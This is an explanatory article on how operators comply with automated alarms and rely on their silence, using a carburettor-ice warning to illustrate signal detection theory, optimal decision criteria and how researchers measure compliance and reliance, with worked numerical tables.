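# Compliance and reliance: how people respond when an automated alarm sounds and when it stays silent

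## Alarms, silence and the two ways of responding

A person can go along with an automated alarm in two ways. Compliance is acting as if the event the alarm is meant to detect is present when it sounds, and reliance is acting as if all is well while it is silent. The terms come from human factors research, which studies how people work with machines, and they apply to any device designed to detect an event and raise an alert, such as smoke detectors, patient monitors, collision warnings and software that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray. The device is called an *aid*, and the person who receives its output and makes the final decision is the *operator*.

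Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) uses the example of a simplified cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, the part of a piston engine that mixes fuel with air. Moisture in the air can freeze there and block the airflow, and even a little ice can reduce the engine's power, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Breaking the Ice* (2023). The usual protection is to heat the incoming air, as the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Piston Engine Icing* (2023) explains.

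When the warning sounds, the pilot can switch on the carburettor heat at once, which is compliance, or she can check her instruments first or carry on as before. She needs the heat if there is ice, but otherwise it reduces engine power for no benefit. In a 1989 letter, the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air accidents, quoted the owner's handbook of one light aircraft, which says pilots should not apply heat without some indication of ice because the loss of power may be critical if they have to abandon a landing and climb away. Running at full throttle with the heat on is also likely to make the fuel detonate in the engine.

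If the warning stays silent, the pilot can leave the heat off and give her attention to navigation and the radio, which is reliance. Or she can keep checking the engine for signs of ice, or apply heat now and then as a precaution. Checking wastes her time if the carburettor is clear, but it might save her if the device has missed the ice. The same NTSB letter describes an approach on which the pilot applied heat but could not get the engine speed back up, and the aeroplane crashed short of the runway. The agency listed carburettor ice among the probable causes.

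A pilot who acts on a false alarm loses power for nothing, and a pilot who relies on the alarm's silence may keep flying while ice chokes the engine. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) name the habits that lead to these errors: over-compliance, which is accepting every alert without confirming it, and over-reliance, which is ceasing to monitor for long stretches because no alert has come. A single error doesn't show that the pilot's habit is wrong, though. If nine alarms in ten are true and ice is deadly, a pilot who applies heat at every alarm will sometimes waste power, but she is still right to do it. Pilots can also trust the alarm too little, by ignoring a true alarm or by double-checking a device that hardly ever misses when they should be flying the aeroplane.

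### Why the definitions leave trust out

The distinction between compliance and reliance began as one about trust. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) had students do a visual detection task that resembled controlling a production plant, with a two-state warning indicator to help them. The students adjusted only partly to how valid the warnings were, and they kept responding to worthless ones throughout the experiment. From these results, Meyer tentatively distinguished compliance and reliance as "two dimensions of users' trust in warning systems". By the 2004 paper, they had become two forms of response.

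The literature has not fully settled whether reliance and compliance are mental states or behaviours. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, describe reliance as a cognitive state. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, refer to two types of trust and calculate both from people's decisions. They also asked participants how confident they felt after each decision, but did not use those ratings in either measure. Drnec and colleagues take the firmest position, that the two terms refer only to observable behaviour and imply no particular psychological cause.

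Their reason is that trust is a poor predictor of use. In the research they review, some operators reported high trust in an automated system but chose to work by hand. Others reported low trust and used a poor system anyway, particularly under a heavy workload. In the carburettor case, for example, a pilot close to the ground may trust the alarm completely and still not comply for a few seconds, leaving the heat off because she needs full power to clear the trees.

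Because compliance and reliance are defined by behaviour, researchers can also test whether trust is a cause of them. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley discuss the hypothesis that trust in signals and trust in non-signals explain the effects of false alarms and misses. They propose that trust has this role only when the operator faces a salient choice and some risk. Studying such links requires measuring trust separately from behaviour. In the experiment in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, participants rated their trust on a five-point scale, and the researchers calculated compliance and reliance from the recorded decisions.

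When compliance and reliance are defined by behaviour, reliance is harder to observe. Compliance usually leaves a visible trace, such as a hand on the heat lever. Reliance consists largely of things the operator does not do, and a pilot who leaves the heat off because the alarm is silent looks much like one who leaves it off because she has just checked the engine herself. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, describe the difference in terms of attention: compliant operators switch quickly from their current task to the alarm, while reliant operators put their resources into other tasks and count on the system to alert them. Researchers turned to signal detection theory to quantify compliance and reliance.

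### Signal detection theory

The theory dates from the 1940s and deals with yes-or-no decisions based on uncertain evidence. An event is either present (*signal*) or absent (*noise*), and a detector, human or mechanical, has to decide which from the evidence it receives.

Douer and Meyer recreated this in a simple laboratory task. Their participants played quality inspectors in a factory and saw rectangles of varying height. Defective items were taller on average than intact ones, but plotting how often each height occurs in each group gives two overlapping bell curves, so a middling rectangle could be either. The inspector has to choose a cutoff height and reject everything above it. Wherever the cutoff falls, some intact items end up above it and some defective ones below.

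A yes-or-no judgment about whether a signal is present has four possible outcomes. A yes is a *hit* if the signal is present and a *false alarm* if it is absent. A no is a *miss* if the signal is present and a *correct rejection* if it is absent. The hit rate is the proportion of signals that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of cases without a signal that get a yes.

Two things determine these rates. One is *sensitivity*, or d' ("d-prime"), which is the distance between the centres of the two bell curves, measured in standard deviations. At d' = 0 the curves coincide and the detector is useless. Douer and Meyer gave participants two automated classifiers, both with the line midway between the curves. The one with d' = 1 caught 69% of the defective items and wrongly flagged 31% of the intact ones. The one with d' = 2.3 caught 87% and wrongly flagged 13%.

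The other is where the line falls. This is called the *criterion* for a person and the *threshold* for an aid, but the mathematics is the same. The criterion is the amount of evidence a person requires before saying yes. The designer normally sets an aid's threshold.

Nobody can see the bell curves inside a person's head, but it is possible to work back to them from the two rates. The tool is the function z, which turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1, z(.16) is about −1. Assume that both curves are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and put the centre of the noise curve at 0, the centre of the signal curve at d' and the cutoff at some point t. The false-alarm rate is the part of the noise curve above t, so z(false-alarm rate) = −t. The hit rate is the part of the signal curve above t, so z(hit rate) = d' − t. Subtracting one from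 the other removes t:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The position of the cutoff comes out of the same two equations. The neutral place for it is halfway between the centres, at d'/2, and the measure c is the distance of the cutoff from that halfway point:

c = −0.5 [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A c of zero is neutral. A negative c is liberal, meaning that little evidence is enough for a yes, and a positive c is conservative. Some papers express the same cutoff as *beta*, the height of the signal curve divided by the height of the noise curve at that point. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the natural logarithm of beta as c times d'. A detector with d' = 1 and c = 1 has a beta of 2.7, so it responds yes only to evidence at least 2.7 times as likely under signal as under noise.

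In Wickens and Colcombe's study, student pilots did a tracking task that stood in for flying while watching a small traffic display, on which an imperfect alert warned of aircraft that would come too close. Each run contained 80 passing aircraft, and with the plain on-or-off alert, 46 of them were true conflicts. The alert had a neutral threshold in the first experiment and a lower one in the second. The table below gives counts from the study to practise on. These counts describe only the alert's performance and don't include the pilots' responses.

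| Quantity | How to compute it | Neutral threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits, misses | counts among the 46 conflicts | 36, 10 | 42, 4 |
| False alarms, correct rejections | counts among the 34 non-conflicts | 10, 24 | 16, 18 |
| Base rate | conflicts ÷ all aircraft | 46/80 = .575 | 46/80 = .575 |
| Hit rate | hits ÷ conflicts | 36/46 = .78 | 42/46 = .91 |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ non-conflicts | 10/34 = .29 | 16/34 = .47 |
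| d' | z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) | 0.78 + 0.54 = 1.32 | 1.36 + 0.07 = 1.43 |
| c | −0.5 [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] | −0.5 (0.78 − 0.54) = −0.12 | −0.5 (1.36 − 0.07) = −0.64 |
| beta | e raised to the power c × d' | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| PPV | hits ÷ all alerts | 36/46 = .78 | 42/58 = .72 |
| NPV | correct rejections ÷ all silences | 24/34 = .71 | 18/22 = .82 |

The *base rate* is the proportion of cases in which the signal is present. The *positive predictive value*, or PPV, is the probability that the signal is present given an alert. The *negative predictive value*, or NPV, is the probability that the signal is absent given silence.

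Operators need the predictive values. A pilot who hears the carburettor alarm needs to know how likely it is that there is ice, which is the PPV. The hit rate doesn't tell her this, because it is the probability that the alarm sounds when there is ice. When the alarm is silent, she needs the NPV, the probability that there is no ice. Wiczorek and colleagues, following Meyer's analysis, state the resulting norm: compliance should depend on the PPV but not the NPV, and reliance should depend on the NPV but not the PPV. Whether people follow this norm is an empirical question.

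The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false. With the neutral threshold, the false-alarm rate is 10 in 34, but the share of false alerts is 10 in 46, which is 1 minus the PPV. Researchers confuse the two as well. Wickens and Colcombe write that a low base rate raises the "false alarm rate" if designers also want few misses. This fits the share of false alerts better, since the base rate does not affect the false-alarm rate of an aid with a given threshold.

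It does enter into both predictive values. Write H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

PPV = Hb / [Hb + F(1 − b)]

NPV = (1 − F)(1 − b) / [(1 − F)(1 − b) + (1 − H)b]

In Douer and Meyer's factory, 40% of the items were defective. The weaker classifier had a PPV of 60% and an NPV of 77%, and the better one had 82% and 91%. Either classifier would have a lower PPV in a factory with fewer defects, even if the device itself were unchanged. The same effect can occur within a single flight. The CAA warns that serious icing is a greater risk at descent power, so an alarm from the same detector, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, is more likely to be correct during descent than in the cruise.

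### Trading misses for false alarms

Sensitivity depends on the sensor and the processing behind it, and improving it usually takes money or better technology. Moving the threshold costs little and may only require turning a knob. *Chasing Carb Ice*, a review in the magazine Aviation Consumer, describes a carburettor-ice detector with a warning light, a horn and a sensitivity knob. Before take-off, the pilot runs full carburettor heat for 30 seconds to make sure there is no ice, then turns the knob until the warning light just goes out. The reviewer calls the probe "hair-triggered" at this setting. The threshold is now barely above the reading of an ice-free carburettor, so the device will detect ice early but will also respond to many things that only resemble ice.

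Moving the threshold does nothing to pull the two bell curves apart. A lower threshold lets more of the signal curve through and more of the noise curve with it. In Wickens and Colcombe's figures the change removed six misses and added six false alarms, and the alert was right about 60 of the 80 aircraft either way. (The d' in the table does rise a little, from 1.32 to 1.43, but with counts this small that means hardly anything. One more false alarm at the lower threshold would bring it down to 1.36.)

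The aids in Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment allow a cleaner comparison, because the researchers chose the settings in advance. Half of all the cases were signals, and two of the aids had the same d' of 1.93. One had a conservative threshold, at c = 0.44, which gave it a PPV of .90 and an NPV of .75. The other had a liberal threshold, at c = −0.44, which gave it a PPV of .75 and an NPV of .90. A designer with a sensor of fixed quality can therefore make either the alarms or the silence more believable, but doing so makes the other less believable.

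Wickens and Colcombe observe that designers typically set alarm thresholds low because they consider misses worse than false alarms. A low threshold makes silence more trustworthy but produces more false alarms, and *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* reports a tendency towards excessive false positives across the fields that use alarms. Setting the threshold low is sensible if the designer considers only the device, but the operator makes the final decision. She is a second detector with her own evidence and criterion, and she may shift that criterion according to whether the alarm has sounded and how often it has been wrong before.

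### The broader use of "reliance"

Outside research that separates compliance from reliance, "reliance" usually has a wider meaning. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review that gave later work much of its vocabulary, uses it for depending on automation in general. Much research on AI advice does the same, and says that a person who accepts a model's answer is "relying" on it, whatever the answer was. This wide sense can include behaviour that the narrow sense calls compliance. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire on complacency, lists "overreliance on flawed systems" under errors of commission. If the error is acting on a false alert, Meyer would call it over-compliance. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, a study of software that marks possible tumours on mammograms, uses "over-reliance" to describe how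 readers treat the software's marks, although a mark is an alert and following it is compliance.

The meaning of "compliance" also varies. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (2023) uses the word for following an automated system's advice, so accepting an all-clear would count too.

From here on, compliance means acting as if the event is present when the alarm sounds, and reliance means acting as if all is well when it is silent. Neither term implies anything about trust. *Dependence* means using an aid's output in either or both of these ways, and it replaces "reliance" where AI researchers use that word in the broad sense. An experimenter who reports only that people "relied on the AI" in 80% of cases has combined compliance and reliance, which a change of threshold should push in opposite directions.

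## What the best use of an alarm would look like

The norm that compliance should depend on the PPV and reliance on the NPV comes from the *contingent criterion model*, which Robinson and Sorkin published in 1985. The model describes how a person could best combine an alarm with her own judgment. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes it as the most common account of how people work with aids that give yes-or-no answers. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) applied signal detection theory to flight decks and control rooms where an automated monitor alerts a human one.

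In the model, the aid first sounds or stays silent. The operator then sets a criterion, which is liberal after an alert and conservative after silence. She then judges her own evidence and says yes if it exceeds that criterion. The alarm changes how much evidence she requires without changing the evidence itself. If the carburettor alarm goes off, a pilot might apply heat because the engine sounds slightly rough, but she might tolerate the same roughness if the alarm stays silent.

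The idea that one person can hold several criteria at once is older than the model. In *Influence of Correlated Visual Cues on Auditory Signal Detection*, Kinchla, Townsend and colleagues (1965) had students listen for a faint tone in noise and say which of two intervals contained it. One of two lights came on before each trial. For the first nine days, the lights did not predict which interval would contain the tone. From the tenth day, without telling the students, the researchers made the tone three times as likely to come in the first interval as in the second after one light, and the reverse after the other. The students gradually chose the more likely interval more often, but their ability to detect the tone did not differ consistently between the lights.

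In a second experiment, with three lights and 7,200 trials per student, all ten students shifted their guesses in the right direction, but none shifted them far enough. When the tone is too faint to hear, the best policy is to always guess the likelier interval. The researchers estimated that after the light that made the first interval 75% likely, the students guessed that interval only about 78% of the time on average.

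### The two optimal criteria

How far the operator should move her criterion depends on p, the probability of a signal once she knows whether the aid has sounded an alert but before she has looked at her own evidence. After an alert, p is the PPV, and after silence it is 1 − NPV, the probability that the aid has missed a signal.

Her own evidence then changes the odds. Let L be the height of the signal curve divided by the height of the noise curve at the value she observes. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a signal become L × p/(1 − p), and she should say yes when

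L × p/(1 − p) × (cost of a miss) > (cost of a false alarm)

Each cost is the difference between the error and the correct response. A false alarm costs whatever the operator loses compared with a correct rejection, and a miss costs whatever she loses compared with a hit. Write U for the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Rearranging gives L > U(1 − p)/p, and since beta is the value of L at the cutoff, the right-hand side is the optimal beta. Putting in the two values of p gives the two settings:

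beta after an alert = U(1 − PPV)/PPV

beta after silence = U × NPV/(1 − NPV)

If the pilot's alarm is right nine times in ten when it sounds, and missing ice is ten times as bad as applying heat unnecessarily, her beta after an alert is 0.1 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.011. She should leave the heat off only if what she sees and hears is more than 90 times as likely with a clear carburettor as with an icy one. Rough impressions from the cockpit will rarely be such strong evidence, so in practice she should apply heat at every alarm.

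### A worked example

Meyer and Kuchar work through a case in which the operator and the aid are both fairly poor detectors, each with a d' of 1. The aid's threshold is slightly liberal at −0.3, and a false alarm is treated as half as bad as a miss, so U = 0.5. Their figures imply that signals occur on half of the trials.

With this threshold, the aid has a hit rate of 79% and a false-alarm rate of 42%, which gives a PPV of .65 and an NPV of .73. The formulas then give the betas, and dividing the natural logarithm of each beta by the operator's d' gives her corresponding cutoff. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to the 2025 study *Leaving money on the table*, sets out this conversion and the hit and false-alarm rates that follow from it. The table gives the results for this example.

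| What the operator knows | Probability of a signal | Optimal beta | Optimal cutoff | Her hit rate | Her false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | .50 | 0.50 | −0.693 | 88% | 58% |
| The aid has sounded | .65 | 0.27 | −1.321 | 97% | 79% |
| The aid is silent | .27 | 1.37 | 0.313 | 57% | 21% |

Without the aid, the operator already leans towards saying yes, because a miss is twice as bad for her as a false alarm. An alert makes her lean further, so she says yes unless her evidence is almost four times as likely under noise as under signal. When the aid stays silent, she says yes only if her evidence at least slightly favours a signal.

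Silence moves the operator's cutoff by about 1.0 and an alert moves it by only about 0.6, because the aid has a liberal threshold. It sounds on 42% of the trials with no signal but stays silent on only 21% of the trials with one, so an alert is weaker evidence than silence. With a conservative aid, the operator should move her cutoff further for an alert than for silence.

Her final decisions are a mixture of those she makes after alerts and those she makes after silence. Her overall hit rate is

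H × (her hit rate after an alert) + (1 − H) × (her hit rate after silence)

where H is the aid's hit rate. The same formula with false-alarm rates throughout gives her overall false-alarm rate. In 100 trials, 50 of them signals, she would catch about 44 signals with or without the aid, but her false alarms would fall from about 29 to 23. Meyer and Kuchar use such calculations to find the most that an operator and an aid can achieve together.

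The ideal operator in this example sometimes disagrees with the aid. She says yes after about 91% of the alerts and no after about 69% of the silences. An observer who counted every disagreement as a failure of compliance or reliance would fault her for decisions that are correct given what she knows. How often she should disagree depends on the quality of her own evidence. If she had none, she would have to respond the same way to every alert, and likewise to every silence.

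### Why the gap depends only on the aid

In terms of H, the aid's false-alarm rate F and the base rate b, the two settings are

beta after an alert = U × (1 − b)/b × F/H

beta after silence = U × (1 − b)/b × (1 − F)/(1 − H)

The part U × (1 − b)/b is the same in both. It is also the beta that the operator should use with no aid at all. Taking logarithms and subtracting removes it:

ln(beta after silence) − ln(beta after an alert) = ln[H(1 − F)/(F(1 − H))]

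The gap between the two log-betas depends only on the aid's hit and false-alarm rates, and in the worked example it is 1.63. If false alarms became as bad as misses, U would rise from 0.5 to 1 and both log-betas would rise by 0.69, leaving the gap at 1.63. A change in the base rate would also shift both by the same amount. With a worthless aid, whose hit rate equals its false-alarm rate, the gap is zero and the operator should act as if the alarm weren't there. With a perfect aid, the gap is infinite and her own evidence should make no difference.

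The optimal difference between the operator's log-betas doesn't depend on her skill, but the distance between her cutoffs on the evidence scale does. Meyer and Kuchar write that the optimal difference "in the cutoff settings" is independent of her sensitivity (d'), which is too broad if cutoffs mean positions on that scale. Those positions are the log-betas divided by d'. In the example her d' is 1, so the two measures coincide. An operator with a d' of 2 and the same aid should put her cutoffs at −0.66 and 0.16, half as far apart, because her evidence is sharper and each step along the scale changes the likelihood ratio more. A researcher who compares people of different skill by the distance between their cutoffs could therefore mistake a skilled operator for one who neglects the alarm.

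### The prediction of independence

Compliance should depend only on the PPV and reliance only on the NPV, because the formula for each setting contains only that predictive value. Suppose two carburettor alarms are right equally often when they sound, but one of them misses far more ice. A pilot should respond the same way to an alert from either, but be more suspicious of silence from the one that misses more.

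"Alone" here refers to the properties of the aid. The consequences of the decision also matter, because U appears in both formulas. For example, losing power is more dangerous than usual close to the ground, so a pilot there should demand more evidence of ice whether the aid gives an alert or stays silent.

The prediction implies that, except in special cases, false alarms and misses should each affect both compliance and reliance. Each extra false alarm replaces a correct silence, so misses make up a larger share of the remaining silences and the NPV falls. If the aid never misses, the NPV stays at 1 however many false alarms there are. Similarly, misses lower the PPV unless the aid never gives a false alarm.

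The side effect is small when false alarms are infrequent, but it can be larger when they are common. If an aid's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 10% and its hit rate stays the same, the optimal beta after an alert doubles, while the optimal beta after silence falls by only about 5%. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, the false-alarm rate is already 42%, and raising it to 60% would increase the optimal beta after an alert by 43% and reduce the optimal beta after silence by 31%. An operator who relied less on such an aid after a run of false alarms might be responding sensibly.

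A fair test has to hold one predictive value constant while the other changes. Wiczorek and colleagues compared aids with the same NPV of .90 and PPVs of .75 and .95. With signals on half of the trials, those values imply that the false-alarm rate falls from 31% to 5%. The hit rate also has to fall, from 92% to 89%, because otherwise the NPV would rise to about .93. They also compared aids with the same PPV and different NPVs. They set out three possible results: compliance and reliance could be independent, each could depend on both predictive values, or only one of them could depend on both.

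### What the model assumes

Meyer and Kuchar's analysis assumes that the operator and the aid have independent evidence, which is the most doubtful of their listed assumptions for real alarms. It means that the aid's errors are unrelated to the operator's, both when a signal is present and when it is absent. The derivation above needs this because it multiplies the odds that the aid supplies by the full weight of the operator's own evidence. If the same thing misleads both of them, she counts that evidence twice. In the extreme case, the alarm is wired to a gauge that the pilot can read just as well herself. An alert then adds nothing, so she shouldn't move her criterion. Meyer and Kuchar accept that aids and operators will often have correlated information, and that this reduces the possible benefit.

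The analysis also assumes that the operator and the overall system have the same payoffs. This excludes, for example, an inspector who loses pay for every good item she rejects but never hears about the defective ones she lets through. She may choose criteria that are best for her but bad for the factory, and her departure from the factory's optimum would then reflect her incentives more than her understanding of the alarm.

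A related assumption is that a given error is equally bad whether or not the alarm sounded. This is questionable where someone may later be blamed. A person may be penalized more for ignoring a true alarm than for missing an event that the alarm also missed. U is then smaller after an alert than after silence, so it no longer cancels, and the best gap is wider than the alarm's hit and false-alarm rates alone would make it.

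The two evidence distributions are assumed to be normal with equal spread, which excludes tasks such as those where signals vary much more than noise. The conversion into cutoffs and d' depends on this assumption, but the formulas for beta don't, because they use only the ratio of the two curves. Meyer and Kuchar also assume that an alert doesn't shift the distributions. Kinchla and colleagues' results support this for faint tones that last a tenth of a second. But where people have time to look again, an alert may make them look harder. Meyer and Kuchar cite signs of this in an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto, where people's sensitivity after an alert seemed to differ from their sensitivity after silence.

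The last two assumptions are that events are independent over time and that every decision is a yes or a no. Carburettor ice fits the independence assumption badly, because ice that is present now will probably still be there in a minute, and a second alarm soon after the first adds little new information. The yes-or-no assumption leaves out the pilot's option of checking her instruments before she decides.

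The model also doesn't account for attention. It assumes that the operator gets her own evidence on every trial without effort, and it covers only how she should weigh that evidence. But much of the value of a silent alarm is that she can stop looking and do something else. Meyer and Kuchar leave workload out of their calculation, and they note that even a fairly insensitive aid may be worth having if it saves effort. So the formula for beta after silence gives the best criterion for an operator who is still watching, but not how much she should watch.

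### A standard, and perhaps a description

Bartlett and McCarley report that in earlier studies people shifted their criteria in the right direction after an alert or silence, but by less than the amount the formulas give as optimal. One explanation is that people use the contingent criterion strategy but adjust too little. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) call this a sluggish contingent cutoff in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*.

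Bartlett and McCarley are more cautious about this explanation, because other strategies produce the same pattern. Suppose an operator with a d' of 1 always keeps her criterion at the neutral point. When she and the aid agree, she gives their shared answer, and when they disagree, she tosses a coin. Her hit and false-alarm rates after an alert would be about 85% and 65%, which gives a criterion of −0.7. After silence it would be +0.7. A researcher would therefore measure a liberal criterion after alerts and a conservative one after silence, even though her own criterion stayed neutral.

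## Measuring compliance and reliance

To measure compliance and reliance, researchers need many trials with known correct answers, an aid that sounds on some of them, and a record of every yes-or-no response. They also need a block of trials without the aid.

They first sort the aided trials into those with an alert and those with silence. In each set, they find the operator's hit rate and false-alarm rate and from these calculate d' and c. The unaided block gives a third pair of values. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* then defines the two responses as differences in c:

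compliance = c(unaided) − c(alert)

reliance = c(silence) − c(unaided)

Compliance is positive when an alert moves the operator towards yes, and reliance is positive when silence moves the operator towards no. A value of zero means the aid made no difference. The signs depend on the formula for c, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that some authors leave out its minus sign, which would make compliance negative.

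This calculation uses the operator's hit and false-alarm rates, not the aid's. Her hit rate after silence is the share of the aid's misses that she catches, and her false-alarm rate after an alert is the share of the aid's false alarms that she accepts.

### Why the unaided block matters

Suppose a pilot applies carburettor heat readily even in an aeroplane with no alarm, and her c there is −0.4. If her c is −0.9 after an alert and 0.1 after silence, the alert and the silence have each shifted it by 0.5. If those two values were compared with zero instead of her c without an alarm, she would seem to comply a great deal and hardly rely at all.

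*Defining and measuring physicians' responses to clinical reminders* (2009) argues for measuring compliance and reliance against behaviour without any cue. This baseline can also reveal responses in the wrong direction, for example if physicians prescribe a treatment less often when a reminder recommends it. The paper therefore lists four possible responses: compliance, reliance, spillover and reactance. It found evidence of compliance but not of reliance in data from a large reminder system for patients with cardiovascular disease.

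A baseline of unaided behaviour also helps when comparing two aids. If people respond the same way to a good alarm and a poor one, they may be ignoring both or following both, and only the baseline can show which. If they respond more strongly to the good alarm, they may still be following the poor one to some extent.

There is a mathematical reason for the subtraction too. The best shift from the unaided criterion is the difference between the optimal log-betas with and without the aid, divided by the operator's own d'. With H and F again as the aid's hit and false-alarm rates, this gives:

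optimal compliance = ln(H/F) / d'

optimal reliance = ln[(1 − F)/(1 − H)] / d'

The base rate and the penalties for errors cancel out, as they do in the difference between the two log-betas. Any personal bias of the operator's, such as a stronger aversion to misses than the experimenter's points justify, also cancels out if it is the same in both blocks.

The first of Douer and Meyer's two experiments had no unaided block, so they measured the gap between the criterion after silence and the criterion after an alert. This gap is the sum of compliance and reliance, because the baseline cancels when the two are added. Participants with a d' of 1 who used the better classifier had a gap of 2.0, while the optimal gap was 3.9. Participants with a d' of 2.3 who used the weaker classifier matched their optimum of 0.7. The first group gave the classifier too little weight, but we can't tell from the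 gap whether they underweighted its alerts, its silences or both.

### A worked estimate

An inspector judges 100 items alone and then 200 with an aid. Half of the items in each block are defective, and the two kinds of error are equally bad. The aid's PPV and NPV are both .80, so in the second block it sounds for 80 of the 100 defective items and 20 of the 100 intact ones. The counts below are invented.

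| Trials | Yes to defective items | Yes to intact items | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | .80 | .20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| After an alert | 76 of 80 | 10 of 20 | .95 | .50 | 1.64 | −0.82 |
| After silence | 13 of 20 | 8 of 80 | .65 | .10 | 1.67 | 0.45 |

After an alert, for example, c is −0.5 [z(.95) + z(.50)] = −0.5 (1.64 + 0) = −0.82. Her compliance is 0 − (−0.82) = 0.82, and her reliance is 0.45 − 0 = 0.45.

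For this aid, H/F and (1 − F)/(1 − H) are both 4, so the best value for both compliance and reliance is ln(4)/1.68, or 0.82. Her compliance is optimal, but her reliance is only a little over half of what it should be.

Her shortfall in reliance adds few errors. She makes 15 in the 100 silent trials (7 misses and 8 false alarms), compared with 20 if she had kept her unaided criterion and almost 14 if she had used the best one. Accuracy changes slowly near the optimum, so a large shortfall in reliance can reduce performance only slightly. The criterion difference measures how much weight she gives the aid, and the effect of a wrong weight on her errors has to be calculated separately.

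The d' column is there as a check. If the inspector looked less carefully whenever the aid was silent, her d' after silence would fall, and the change in c would describe only part of the aid's effect on her. Here d' hardly changes. A difference in d' doesn't prove that attention changed, however. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d' is unaffected by response bias only if the signal and noise curves are normal and equally wide, and that a yes-or-no task can't test this. If the signal curve were a quarter wider than the noise curve, lowering the cutoff by one standard deviation of the noise would reduce the calculated d' by 0.2, even if the operator saw as well as before.

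### Reading the numbers

A compliance score means little unless it is compared with the optimal score. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback*, the 80 students had an average unaided d' of about 1.79. Half used a strong aid, with a PPV and NPV of .90, and half used a weak one, with both at .70. Signals made up half of the trials and students lost ten points for either type of error, so the formulas give an optimal shift of about 1.23 in each direction for the strong aid and 0.47 for the weak one.

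| Aid and condition | Optimal shift | Mean compliance | Mean reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, with feedback | 1.23 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Strong, no feedback | 1.23 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Weak, with feedback | 0.47 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Weak, no feedback | 0.47 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A compliance of 0.6 is slightly too high for the weak aid, and 0.8 is too low for the strong one. The researchers thought that students with the weak aid should have ignored it, because they were better detectors than it was. Under the contingent criterion model, however, the students should have given it some weight, provided that its errors were unrelated to theirs.

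Still, the students' final decisions were less accurate with the weak aid than without it (a d' of 1.6 against 1.8). The group means don't explain this. In the group with feedback, the standard deviation of compliance was 0.5, almost as large as the mean, so some students may have followed the aid far too much while others ignored it, even though the average was close to the optimum.

Stanislaw and Todorov note that many authors now prefer c to beta as a measure of bias, partly because c doesn't change with d'. That makes c a good measure of how readily a person says yes, but the log-beta scale (c times d') is better for comparing how much weight people of different skill give an aid. On that scale, the inspector's compliance is 1.35 and her reliance 0.75, and the best value of each is 1.39 whatever her skill.

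### Other measures

The simplest alternative is to count how often the operator does what the aid indicates. The inspector says yes after 86 of the 100 alerts and no after 79 of the 100 silences, so her compliance and reliance look similar by this measure.

A response rate can also include agreement that the aid did not cause. A second, more accurate inspector, who has a hit rate of .95 and a false-alarm rate of .05 and never looks at the aid, would still say yes to 77% of its alerts and no after 77% of its silences, because she and the aid are both usually right. Subtracting her unaided rate doesn't solve the problem. She says yes to half of all items without the aid, so her compliance would appear to be 27 percentage points, but only because the proportion of defective items is higher among the alerts than in the unaided block. Stanislaw and Todorov note more generally that hit rates, false-alarm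 rates and percentages correct all mix sensitivity with bias.

It is better to split agreement by whether the aid was right. The first inspector accepts 95% of the true alerts and 50% of the false ones, and 90% of the correct silences and 35% of the incorrect ones. These figures are her hit and false-alarm rates in another form, so they are enough to calculate d' and c, but they can mislead when read one at a time. An ideal operator with her eyesight and this aid would accept about 49% of the false alerts, so her 50% is close to ideal, even though it looks like gross over-compliance. The ideal operator would also accept about 49% of the incorrect silences. The inspector accepts only 35% because she relies on the aid too little, though this looks like admirable vigilance. As a result, she makes 8 false alarms after silence, where the ideal operator would make about 4.

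The same problem affects one of the older measures that Douer and Meyer list, the probability that a person detects the system's failures. A person who ignores a good aid entirely may score well on this measure.

Response times can indicate compliance and reliance independently of what the operator decides. If she finds a defect faster after an alert than she does unaided, the time saved is a sign of compliance. Faster acceptance of intact items after silence is a sign of reliance. Researchers usually compare only correct responses. But a pilot who checks her instruments for five seconds after an alert and then applies heat has still complied, even though her slow response lowers her measured compliance. Practice also makes people faster without the aid, so the aid can save them less time. The measure also depends on when the cue appears. In Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, it appeared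 two seconds before the picture, so participants could choose an answer before seeing the picture. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback*, it appeared one second after the picture, so a quick participant could answer before seeing the cue.

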